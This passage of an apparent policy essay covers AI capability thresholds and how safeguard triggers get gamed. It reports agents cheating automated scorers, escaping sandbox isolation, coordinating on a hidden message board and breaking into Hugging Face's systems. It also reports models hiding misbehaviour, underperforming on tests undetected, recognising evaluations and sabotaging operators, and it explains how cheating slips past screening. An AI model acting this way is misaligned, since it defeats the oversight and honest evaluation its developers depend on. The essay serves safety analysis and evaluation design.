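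The third method predicts success on hard tasks from general capability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models to show that a few underlying dimensions account for most differences in benchmark scores. Those dimensions were enough to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler non-agentic tests.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) offers a cheaper way to estimate scores on four agent benchmarks, using small sets of ordinary test questions chosen because their results best predict those scores. When each of 14 models was left out in turn, the method predicted its scores with an average error of under four percentage points, at less than 1% of the cost of the full tests. It also correctly identified the stronger of two models about 85% of the time. A developer could use such a proxy every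 week during training, when a full test would take days. But the left-out models came from the same period as the rest, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would work for models a year ahead.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used older models to estimate, for each amount of training compute, a score that only a small share of models should exceed. Then they did a harder check, testing these limits on newer models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models within the limit was less than two percentage points from the expected share. In mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising, so a developer relying on the older fit would have underestimated how well newer models could score.

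Predictions for individual tasks are less mature. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies item response theory, the method behind the ECI, to single tasks. Given a randomly chosen success and failure, the fitted model gives the success a higher probability 93.7% of the time, but this was measured on the same results used to fit the model. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) extends this approach to new tasks by having a language model rate features such as how much specialist knowledge a task requires. Its ability to predict results for new agents is more limited.

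All these methods work poorly for abilities that models barely have yet. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve. If every model scores near zero on a test of stealth, the scores could stay there for three years or rise sharply with the next release. The ability that arrives last determines when the danger arises, and it is often the one with the least useful data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that decision-makers track specific indicators because forecasting methods are limited. For a lagging ability, that could mean testing its easier prerequisites and watching for the first partial successes.

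### From a forecast to a margin

A threshold has to allow for everything that happens between a model reaching it and the safeguard working. Suppose a developer tests monthly, so up to one month can pass before the next test. Testing takes half a month, the decision another half, and building a secure system nine months. The lead time is 11 months. The size of the margin is

dangerous level ÷ threshold = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time).

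| Margin | Lasts, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Lasts, if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| Fourfold | 7 months | 14 months |
| Eightfold | 11 months | 21 months |
| Sixteenfold | 14 months | 28 months |

For this developer, the margin is about eightfold at the faster pace and threefold at the slower one. If the danger begins at a horizon of 160 hours, the threshold should be about 19 hours at the faster pace, or 54 at the slower.

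The best models have already passed 19 hours. Starting from 40 hours, they would reach 160 in about seven months, well before an 11-month project could finish. The developer would need a quick measure to cover the gap, such as restricting who can use the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company did this with a model built for very long tasks, pausing internal access after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests and a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions.

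The margin also has to allow for faster progress. Another 1.9-fold speed-up, like the one EconoTimes reported at Anthropic, would cut a fourfold margin from seven months to under four months.

Errors in the dangerous level also matter. ErnestScribbler found that a shared bias in the human timings could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If the developer set the 160-hour level from what models with that measured horizon can do, the bias affects both the level and the models' measured horizons, so it cancels out. If the developer set it from an estimate of how long the operation would take a human team, the margin may need to be 2.3 times larger. But Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google suggests that test scores greatly overstate practical ability. If so, a large margin would trigger safeguards long before they were needed.

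An ability with no steady trend, such as stealth, has no doubling time to use in this formula, so the developer has to set the margin in months. Suppose the ability to break in has already arrived, the ability to run long operations will arrive in six months, and the best forecast for stealth is 15 months from now, with a standard deviation of five months. If the developer subtracts the 11-month lead time and waits four months to start, it has a 50% chance of finishing too late. Starting today reduces that chance to 21%. To reduce it to 4%, as in the earlier example about expected damage, the developer would have to finish in about six months.

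### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The company called it a "warning shot". The agents' skill, coordination, motive and access combined over a few days, but the evidence for each had appeared at a different time.

| Condition | What happened | Evidence before the break-in |
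|---|---|---|
| Skill | The agents found and combined security flaws that nobody had known about. | OpenAI was still running the tests intended to measure this. |
| Coordination | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate exchanged messages and divided up the work. | The first message appeared on 12 May, and staff saw such activity in late May. |
| Motive | The agents wanted to pass tasks they could not solve honestly. | METR reported on 26 June that one of the models cheated at a record rate. |
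| Access | The agents reached the internet from an environment that should have prevented it. | Staff saw this in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Together they reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents were willing to fail their own tasks to gather information for the others.

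The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many already had an answer that would have passed, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got it. A forecaster would probably not have predicted that particular mistake, but the general pressure was easier to see. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates from these figures that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

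The four conditions were far from independent. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, and by looking for ways to cheat they found the gap in their isolation and each other. If each condition had a 10% chance, a planner who treated them as independent would put the chance of all four at one in 10,000, when it could be as high as one in ten if one cause produced them all.

A headline number would have given an ambiguous warning at best. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got a time horizon of about 11 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours, when it counted cheating as failure. When it counted cheating as success, the horizon was beyond 270 hours. The two results differ by 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the recent pace. METR trusted neither figure and judged from other evidence that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. METR also had no test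 of the research model that carried out most of the attack.

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when measuring general software ability, but it discards useful evidence about loss of control, because a model that succeeds by exploiting flaws in its test environment has demonstrated one of the relevant abilities. METR reported the cheating, along with attempts to conceal misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared such problems, and it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk at the time. The break-in does not refute that judgment, since it was not a catastrophe, but the cheating rate turned out to be a better warning than the horizon.

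A separate threshold for hacking would have come closer to catching this danger, since hacking was the skill involved. But a test that gives each agent its own task and treats the agents as isolated would understate what hundreds of them can do together. The decision about safeguards also came too late. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards to decide which safeguards the models would need on release, and the damage happened during the tests. A trigger for this danger has to apply before testing starts, based on results from earlier models and proxies that are easy to measure.

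The clearest warnings came from what the agents were already doing. Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. About six weeks earlier, in late May, staff saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. The alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the code ran. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff looked into the alert and decided not to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the access route it knew about, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. Agents had a new message board running by 8 July, the day the rebuilding finished.

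Two weeks is enough time to stop a test, though not to design a new security system. The decision was delayed because the people handling the July outage did not know about the message board or what it meant. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also found that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

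Behaviour too rare to show up in a small trial can still be likely when many agents run. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If each independently had a one in 10,000 chance of starting something like the message board, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 would do so. A trial with 1,000 agents would miss the problem about nine times in ten. Bouke warns that the agents may not be independent, since copies of one model tend to behave alike and communication between agents can change the odds for all of them.

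Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor interviewed in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), faults OpenAI for relying on one assessment at the start of the test. He argues that every new tool or ability an agent gains during a long task should prompt a reassessment of what it can do and whether the task should continue. By that standard, the first unauthorised message in May called for a new assessment, even though no model's test score had changed.

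## Protecting the trigger against gaming

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to learn how an automatic scorer worked. Developers also have reasons to study any score that triggers costly safeguards.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. It also lists four mechanisms behind the law, from a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. All four can affect a capability test.

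*Regressional* Goodhart comes from an imperfect correlation between a measure and the quality it stands for. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will not always get the best ones. Suppose a developer tests ten equally able versions of a model, and the test has a typical error of three points. On average, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high and the lowest about 4.6 points too low. The developer could advertise the highest score and report the lowest to a regulator.

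*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes scores outside the range where the measure and the goal were related. Among models that score between 20% and 80% on a hacking test, a higher score usually means more skill. But the last few points before 100% may depend on remembering published attacks, as OpenAI suspected when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench.

In *causal* Goodhart, the score and the ability are correlated, but changing one does not change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better because they are informative, although padding an answer does not improve it. The time horizon has the same weakness, since fixing a model's careless mistakes on short tasks can lower its horizon.

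*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes *adversarial* Goodhart, in which adversaries try to game the chosen proxy. The adversary can be a company or the model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set this mechanism aside because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate a measure. When researchers tell it to, GPT-6 Astra can already do badly on tests without being detected.

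In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If a test's scores are slightly wrong for every model, an extreme score is merely uninformative. If the scores are badly wrong for a few models, perhaps because those models have memorised the answers, anyone who selects for extreme scores will tend to pick those models.

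Companies want high scores on tests that customers look at and low scores on tests that can trigger obligations, much as banks adjust the indicators they report to supervisors. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) contains both kinds of score. Outside firms ran most of the coding and office-work tests and compared the model with its rivals. xAI ran the honesty test itself and compared the result only with its own previous model. This gave the company an opportunity to game the honesty score, but it is not evidence that the company did so.

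### Training on similar tasks

In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot*, an online forum post, pointed out that only 14 tasks in METR's original suite took people between one and four hours. The best models' horizons fell in that range for most of the year. Published descriptions give the topic of each task, and most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning work. A developer could write or buy similar exercises, train on them and raise its model's horizon without seeing the test. It could also do this by accident, because customers want models that are good at such work.

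A few tasks make a large difference to the measured horizon. One comment on the post gives overall scores of 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, which had about twice the horizon. If all 170 tasks counted equally, the five-point gap would be eight or nine tasks. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend does not depend on the choice of curve. But a co-author of the original paper agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks are among the main reasons people read too much into the horizon. METR has since changed its suite, so the figure of 14 is out of date, but the problem will probably recur because a suite will usually have few of the longest tasks.

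The post shows that this kind of gaming would be easy, but not that anyone has done it. Grok 4.6 provides better evidence that training a model on work similar to a test raises its score. xAI trained the model partly on anonymised records of people using Cursor, a coding tool. When Cursor tested it on tasks modelled on its users' work, Grok 4.6 came first, but it came between third and sixth on the other five coding tests in the model card. Nothing in the card suggests that xAI trained on the test questions, and Cursor's users may well benefit from the model's skill at these tasks. But anyone who saw only Cursor's result would overrate the model's general coding ability.

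Training to the test raises scores, so it mostly causes false alarms in a capability trigger. Leaving a subject out of training can lower scores and keep the trigger from firing when it should. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of METR's tasks of one to two hours but none of the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. According to the post, Anthropic may have avoided training on hacking for safety reasons. If so, a sensible precaution also lowered the model's general time horizon. A developer could deliberately leave out a subject to stay under a threshold.

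### Exploiting the scorer

Models exploit flaws in scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol did this so often that its time horizon depended mainly on whether cheating counted as success. METR screens for cheating in two stages. First, a language model and a keyword search flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

Reviewers can reject only cheating that someone has flagged. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 20 more. If the screening finds 16 of the 20, METR will record a score of 54%. Suppose the next model is no more capable but hides its cheating better. If the screening finds only 10 of the 20, the score will be 60%, and a planner would mistake the six-point rise for greater capability.

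Undetected cheating on a test of ability makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution, but a model that works out what the grader is looking for in a test of honesty would appear safer than it is. The METR results do not show this happening, but it is a possibility to guard against.

### Testing with too little effort

A developer can keep a score low by not trying very hard to raise it. Grok 4.6 scored 53% on a test of electrical engineering and chip design at the "high" reasoning setting, and 60% at "xhigh". xAI reported several coding and engineering results at the higher setting, but reported results on dangerous biological knowledge only at the lower one. Scores can also differ between versions of a product. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives a score of 60% on a virology test for the API version, and 71% for the web version.

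These gaps are large enough to determine whether a model crosses a threshold. They do not show that xAI chose a weaker set-up on purpose. Extra reasoning may also help less with biology than with circuits. Outsiders cannot tell a deliberate choice from an ordinary limit on time and money, which is a good reason to regulate testing effort rather than motive.

### Models that recognise a test

xAI (2025) acknowledged in its December framework that a model may change its behaviour, intentionally or not, if it recognises a test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model voiced awareness of being tested at a rate of 9% in simulated scenarios that put it under pressure to misbehave. The company had tried to make the scenarios realistic, and it warns that the model may also have been aware without saying so.

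If a model can recognise tests without saying so, its test results could be badly misleading. Suppose a model lies 40% of the time in ordinary use, but only 10% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 9% of the tests, its measured rate will be 37%, close to its rate in ordinary use. If it recognises 80% of them, the measured rate will be 16%.

To underperform deliberately, a model needs both the ability and a reason. Researchers have demonstrated the ability in GPT-6 Astra and in the experiments where models scored lower after being told that high scores would bring restrictions, but in both cases the researchers supplied the reason. Neither result shows a model lowering its score on its own initiative during a real safeguard assessment. But because Astra's underperformance went undetected, the absence of known cases is only weakly reassuring.

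### Rewriting the threshold

A company can also change the rule and leave the test as it is. In 2025, OpenAI moved evading safeguards and preventing shutdown into categories that have no thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, when the next levels might have required a pause. Both changes are public, but the motives are harder to establish. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as a test that has become too easy. xAI's threshold for loss of control is a useful case because the company published a number and later its models' scores.

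On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) issued a framework under which it would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark of 1,000 questions. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be advantageous, asks it in a separate conversation what it believes, and compares the answers. For example, a model promoting a product might deny that the maker had ever recalled it, then confirm the recall when asked neutrally. An answer counts as a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts them. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model lies.

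Under this definition, a model can appear more honest without lying less often when it has a clear belief. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, has consistent beliefs on 800, and contradicts those beliefs on 480. Its rate is 48%, so it passes, although it lied on 60% of the questions where it had a clear belief. If the next version has consistent beliefs on only 700 questions and lies on 60% of those, its rate falls to 42% only because it has fewer consistent beliefs. A model can also lower its rate by giving evasive answers, since these don't contradict its beliefs.

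| Model | Results published | Dishonesty rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | with an instruction to be honest |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | same method as Grok 4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2025 | 47% or 63% | with or without reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% or 46% | with or without reasoning |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | modified version of MASK |
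| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | new grading |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | new grading, corrected after release |

xAI first broke its own rule within a week. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a rate of 71.9%. The company explained that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, and that the model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than Grok 4's. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted on an online forum, notes that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking the rule. It also questions why a coding agent should be exempt from concerns about loss of control. This objection is strong, because coding agents run commands on real computers.

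Grok 4.1 narrowly passed with a score of 49%. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three points either way. If the questions are a fair sample of such situations, the chance that the true rate was above 50% is roughly one in four. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also shows a rise in *sycophancy*, the model's tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer, which no threshold covered. The rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without.

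xAI's December 2025 framework kept the MASK threshold, but the framework of 30 June 2026 contains neither MASK nor any other numeric limit. xAI (2026) now relies on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the honesty score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The August card states that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological knowledge, but the published framework gives no figures for them. The company has since released Grok 4.7, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

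xAI's latest published score before it dropped the limit was 27%, so it was probably not escaping an imminent failure. It had come closest to the limit seven months earlier and kept the rule then. Whatever the reason, the company no longer has a published number that it can break.

### Passing without becoming safer

Several of the scores in the table could have improved without any change in what the model would do outside the test. For Grok 4, xAI added an honesty instruction to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before each conversation, and this sharply reduced lying. The resulting score fairly measures the product as sold, but the protection disappears if a thief, or an employee running the model internally, removes the instruction. The reasoning setting also matters. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists two rates for that model, one that passes and one that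 fails.

xAI thinks Grok 4.20's lower dishonesty rate may come from better instruction-following, which also made the model more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. It cooperated in 32% of those scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4. In a separate test, attackers hijacked the model as an agent 33% of the time, up from 5% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning, although the test set-ups may have differed. How easily a model can be hijacked may well matter more for loss of control than how often it lies in conversation.

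The largest fall, about fortyfold between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, came with the new grading, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a reasonable correction in principle, since an actor reading a script is not lying. But an agent that negotiates for a company is also playing a role, and its false statements can do harm. Neither card gives a score under the old grading, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall came from the model. The list of corrections to the Grok 4.6 card also omits the original honesty score.

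Even a genuine pass on MASK would reveal little about loss of control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That goes slightly too far, because people who oversee AI agents depend on honest reports of what the agents have done. But MASK tests whether a model lies when the test pressures it to, and a model that resists that pressure might still deceive its developer to pursue a goal of its own. The 50% limit was also extremely lax.

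The number was still useful because anyone could compare 71.9 with 50, as a critic did within weeks, whereas nobody can check an "overall judgment" that way. The benchmark was also public, which helped. xAI's other numeric limit allowed models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry requests, but the requests were private. The Grok 4.1 card reports that earlier results on another private test of refusals had mistakenly covered only the English prompts, although the test had six languages, an error that an outsider could hardly have found.

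A better commitment would have set a stricter limit, fixed the test conditions and specified what would happen after a breach. Test conditions can determine the result. Grok 4.1's filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests in their plain form, but 20% when the testers added injected instructions, so a limit of one in 20 means little unless the rule specifies which kind of request counts.

### Defences

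Keeping tasks private prevents memorisation, and METR runs its own through services that agree not to retain the data. Developers can still train a model on similar work, so the evaluator should also replace some tasks each year and include subjects it has not announced. It needs to keep enough old tasks to compare new scores with earlier ones. Outsiders cannot check private tasks, so someone other than the developer must be able to inspect them.

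Outside testers reduce the developer's control over the result. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader tests and its work with a range of outside testers. Outside testers are not always independent, though. Cursor tested xAI's Grok 4.6 after helping to develop it. A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the tester and charging the developer for the work.

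To guard against weak elicitation, a developer should have to run its safety tests with a set-up at least as strong as any it uses in its advertised results. Under that rule, xAI would have had to test Grok 4.6's biological knowledge at the "xhigh" setting. The developer should also declare the tools, the number of attempts and the limit on how much text the model could produce. METR already checks whether models reached such a limit before finishing, and corrects faults in its software that cause failures unrelated to ability.

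To deter a company from hiding a result, the penalty must be larger than G / q, where G is what the company gains by hiding it and q is the chance of being caught. If a company avoids $2 billion of safeguards and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion. If spot checks raised the chance to 50%, anything above $4 billion would be enough. Penalties should be light for companies that report their own mistakes. xAI disclosed the English-only error itself, and the prospect of a large fine might have persuaded it not to.

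Fines do nothing about a model that underperforms on a test without being told to. Testers can compare its score with how well it does the same kind of work for staff or customers. If it repairs difficult security flaws for them but fails to repair easy ones in the test, the developer should assume that it has the ability until someone explains the gap.

### Whether many measures are harder to game

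Using several measures can make gaming harder or easier, depending on who decides which of them count. Suppose a dangerous model takes five tests, and the developer has a 50% chance of gaming each one, independently of the others. If crossing the threshold on any test triggers the safeguards, the developer must game all five, and its chance of avoiding the safeguards is about 3%. If the developer can choose afterwards which test is most relevant, it needs to game only one, and its chance rises to about 97%.

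The tests that trigger safeguards have to differ from one another. A model that recognises one question-and-answer test will probably recognise others, so five such tests may protect little better than one. A better set might combine a private test of ability, records of the model's behaviour in internal use, and an attempt by outsiders to make it evade monitoring. A single trick is less likely to distort all three. The disadvantage is more false alarms, so when a model crosses only one threshold, a regulator might respond with closer testing before it requires the most expensive safeguards.

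xAI's cards show how easily a measure can drop out when the company chooses the list. In April 2026, the Grok 4.20 card reported how often the model sabotaged its operators and how often it mentioned being in a test. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards have no section on either. There may be a harmless reason, such as a replacement still in development. A rule could allow for this by letting a developer retire a test only after running it alongside the replacement on at least one model and publishing both results. Until then, the stricter result would count. If xAI had done this with MASK, readers would know how much of the fortyfold fall came from the new grading.

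## Lessons from hazard scales in other fields

Weather forecasters, doctors, nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors have used triggers of this kind for decades, and have had to correct most of them. Five of their scales use different methods to turn measurements into a rating.

| Scale | How it produces a rating | What a high rating leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale | Wind speed alone | Evacuation planning and public alarm |
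| US Air Quality Index | The worst of several pollutants | Health advice, first for people most at risk |
| National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) | Points for vital signs added together, with an exception for one extreme sign | Closer monitoring and medical review |
| International Nuclear Event Scale | Officials' judgment against written criteria | Communication with the public and other countries |
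| Basel score for large banks | A weighted average of many indicators, cut into steps | Extra capital |

### Hurricanes: wind speed and the water it leaves out

The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* categorizes hurricanes only by their maximum sustained wind speed. Category 1 starts at 74 miles per hour and Category 5 at 157. But water kills far more people than wind. *New data from the past ten years reveal increased prominence of freshwater*, by Brennan, Brown and Pope, attributes 49% of direct US deaths from tropical cyclones between 1963 and 2012 to storm surge (sea water that a storm pushes ashore), 27% to flooding from rain and 8% to wind.

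The 1975 version of the Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale gave a range of storm surge heights and central pressures for each category. The surge heights were often wrong, because surge also depends on a storm's size and movement, the depth of the water near the shore and the shape of the land. Hurricane Ike came ashore in 2008 as a Category 2 storm with a surge of 15 to 20 feet, while Hurricane Charley, a Category 4 storm in 2004, produced only 6 to 7 feet (NOAA, 2010). The National Weather Service's *New Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Is Implemented for the 2010 Hurricane Season* (2010) announced that the scale would no longer include surge, pressure or flooding. Forecasters continued to publish expected surge heights separately.

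When Hurricane Sandy reached New Jersey in 2012, its winds were only about 80 miles per hour, but its surge killed 41 people in the United States. The National Weather Service's *Hurricane/Post-Tropical Cyclone Sandy, October 22–29, 2012* (2013) found that the forecasts were good. Forecasters had predicted 4 to 8 feet of flooding more than two days ahead. But New Jersey and New York had no hurricane warning, because Sandy was becoming a non-tropical storm and the rules then required local offices to issue non-tropical warnings for such storms. In a later survey, 79% of coastal residents said the surge had affected their area more than they expected.

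The missing hurricane warning probably mattered less than this suggests. Surveys found no statistical difference in evacuation rates between Sandy and Hurricane Irene a year earlier, which did have a hurricane warning. Many people believed Sandy had one too, but they lacked a clear idea of where the water would go. In Connecticut, a coastal flooding specialist explained this to officials, who moved about $100 million worth of new rail cars out of the flood zone.

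Many people had asked for a separate storm surge scale, but the National Hurricane Center thought a scale would not convey the threat well and chose warnings tied to places instead. Under the system described in its *Storm surge watch & warning to become operational in 2017* (2017), forecasters issue a watch when life-threatening flooding is possible, generally within 48 hours, and a warning when there is a danger of it within about 36 hours. Surge may arrive at a different time and place from the worst winds. Most coastal residents can stay home through the wind, but they generally have to leave before a surge. Forecasters can issue either alert early if strong winds would otherwise cut an evacuation short.

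Three Category 4 hurricanes hit the United States in the first season of the new storm surge warnings, and a preliminary count found no surge deaths. NOAA's *New storm surge watches and warnings saved lives* gives the warnings much of the credit. One season was too little evidence for that claim, and in 2022 the surge from Hurricane Ian killed 41 people in Florida, as many as Sandy's surge had killed. Brennan and colleagues found that surge caused only 11% of direct deaths between 2013 and 2022, but flooding from rain caused 57%, partly because rain flooding from Hurricane Harvey drowned 65 people.

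Wind speed may not be the best single number. Klotzbach, Needham and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum pressure outperforms maximum wind speed in predicting hurricane storm surge, damage*, find that peak surge has a correlation of −0.78 with a storm's central pressure at landfall and 0.68 with its wind speed. Squaring these correlations shows that pressure accounts for about 61% of the variation in surge and wind for 46%. Pressure does better partly because it reflects a storm's size. The Weather Service dropped pressure, among other measures, in 2010.

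Adding more kinds of data improves predictions of hurricane losses further. *Combining hazard, exposure and vulnerability data to predict historical United States hurricane losses* (Vessey, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical error of $35.6 billion when a storm's cost is predicted from wind speed alone. The error falls to $7.0 billion when the prediction also uses other features of the storm, the property in its path and how easily that property is damaged. Weights chosen to fit past storms may do less well on future ones, but the gap is large. Vessey and colleagues still call the Saffir-Simpson scale an effective tool for communicating with the public.

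In *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better scale would change what people do, using a sample of 4,000 residents of coastal states. The new scale rates wind, surge and rain separately, then takes the highest of the three as the overall category, adding one if two hazards share a rating of 3 or more. Under this scale, an imaginary storm with Category 1 winds and 31 inches of rain becomes a Category 5. All participants saw the same forecasts in miles per hour, feet and inches, but only half saw the new categories.

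Participants who saw the new categories identified the main hazard in an average of 3.7 of ten storms, compared with 1.3 for the others. When the new scale raised a storm by two or more categories, they said they were slightly more willing to evacuate (4.3 versus 4.1 on a five-point scale). For storms with the same category on both scales, they were less willing (2.7 versus 3.1). Mol and colleagues suggest that seeing "Category 2" beside eight feet of surge may reassure people. Separate ratings therefore taught people more about the danger but made some of them less cautious about moderate storms.

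### Air quality: the worst pollutant counts

The US Air Quality Index converts the concentration of each pollutant into a number on a common scale, where values above 100 are unhealthy for at least some people. The conversion uses straight lines between fixed breakpoints. For fine particles, concentrations of 35.5 to 55.4 micrograms per cubic metre correspond to index values of 101 to 150. A reading of 45 is 48% of the way through that range, so its index value is 124.

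Suppose ozone scores 67 on the same day. The city reports 124 and names fine particles as the cause. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires a report to name the groups at particular risk whenever the index is above 100. An average of the two scores would be about 96, so people with asthma would get no warning. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) made daily reports compulsory for metropolitan areas of more than 350,000 people, and listed ease of creation and understanding among the advantages of the index.

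A worst-case index can reflect only the pollutants it measures. EPA's index counted fine particles, which reach deep into the lungs, only as part of a broader measure of particles until *Air Quality Index Reporting* (1999) gave them a separate place and added a category for air that is unhealthy for sensitive groups. A worst-case index also ignores combinations. A day when four pollutants score 95 gets the same rating as a day when one scores 95 and the rest are near zero. Canada's Air Quality Health Index accounts for combinations by adding up the estimated health effects of three pollutants.

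EPA changes the AQI breakpoints as medical evidence improves. Ten micrograms of fine particles scored 42, or "Good", until 2024, when EPA lowered the top of that category from 12 micrograms to 9. The same air now scores 53, or "Moderate". EPA applies the current breakpoints to every year in its historical summaries, according to its *Do all AQI plots use the most current AQI breakpoints*, so the change does not look like a sudden worsening of the air. It can do this because it keeps the original concentrations.

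### Vital signs: a total with an exception

Nurses in British hospitals use NEWS2, published by the Royal College of Physicians in 2017, to spot patients who are getting worse. They score each of six vital signs from 0 to 3 and add 2 points if the patient is receiving extra oxygen, for a maximum of 20.

| Vital sign | 0 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12 to 20 | 8 or fewer, or 25 or more |
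| Oxygen in the blood | 96% or more | 91% or less |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111 to 219 | 90 or less, or 220 or more |
| Pulse | 51 to 90 | 40 or less, or 131 or more |
| Consciousness | alert | newly confused or not fully responsive |
| Temperature | 36.1 to 38.0 °C | 35.0 °C or less |

A total of 5 or 6 triggers an urgent review, and 7 or more triggers an emergency assessment. A single sign that scores 3 also triggers a review by the patient's medical team, whatever the total. Suppose one patient breathes 26 times a minute and is otherwise normal. The total is only 3, so a rule based on the total alone would miss this patient, but the medical team reviews them because one sign scores 3. A second patient has 22 breaths a minute (2 points), a pulse of 112 (2 points) and a temperature of 38.5 °C (1 point). A rule based only on the worst sign would miss this patient, because no sign scores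 3, but the total of 5 triggers an urgent review.

Smith and colleagues (2013) tested the original version of the score on 198,755 sets of observations from 35,585 hospital admissions. When they compared a set taken within 24 hours of a death with one that was not, the first had the higher score about 89% of the time. For cardiac arrest, the figure was only 72%. Jarvis and colleagues (2015) calculated that the exception, calling a doctor whenever any one measurement scored 3, would increase doctors' workload by 40% but raise the number of bad outcomes detected only from 2.99 to 3.08 a day. In its 2017 revision, the College kept the exception but made the response to it milder.

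The College also added new-onset confusion in the patient to the list of signs, and a second oxygen scale for patients whose lung disease makes low readings normal for them. The second scale was sensible but may not have worked. Pimentel and colleagues (2019) found that, among patients at risk of the breathing failure such disease can cause, the new score was slightly worse than the old one at identifying those about to die.

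### Nuclear accidents: rating by judgment

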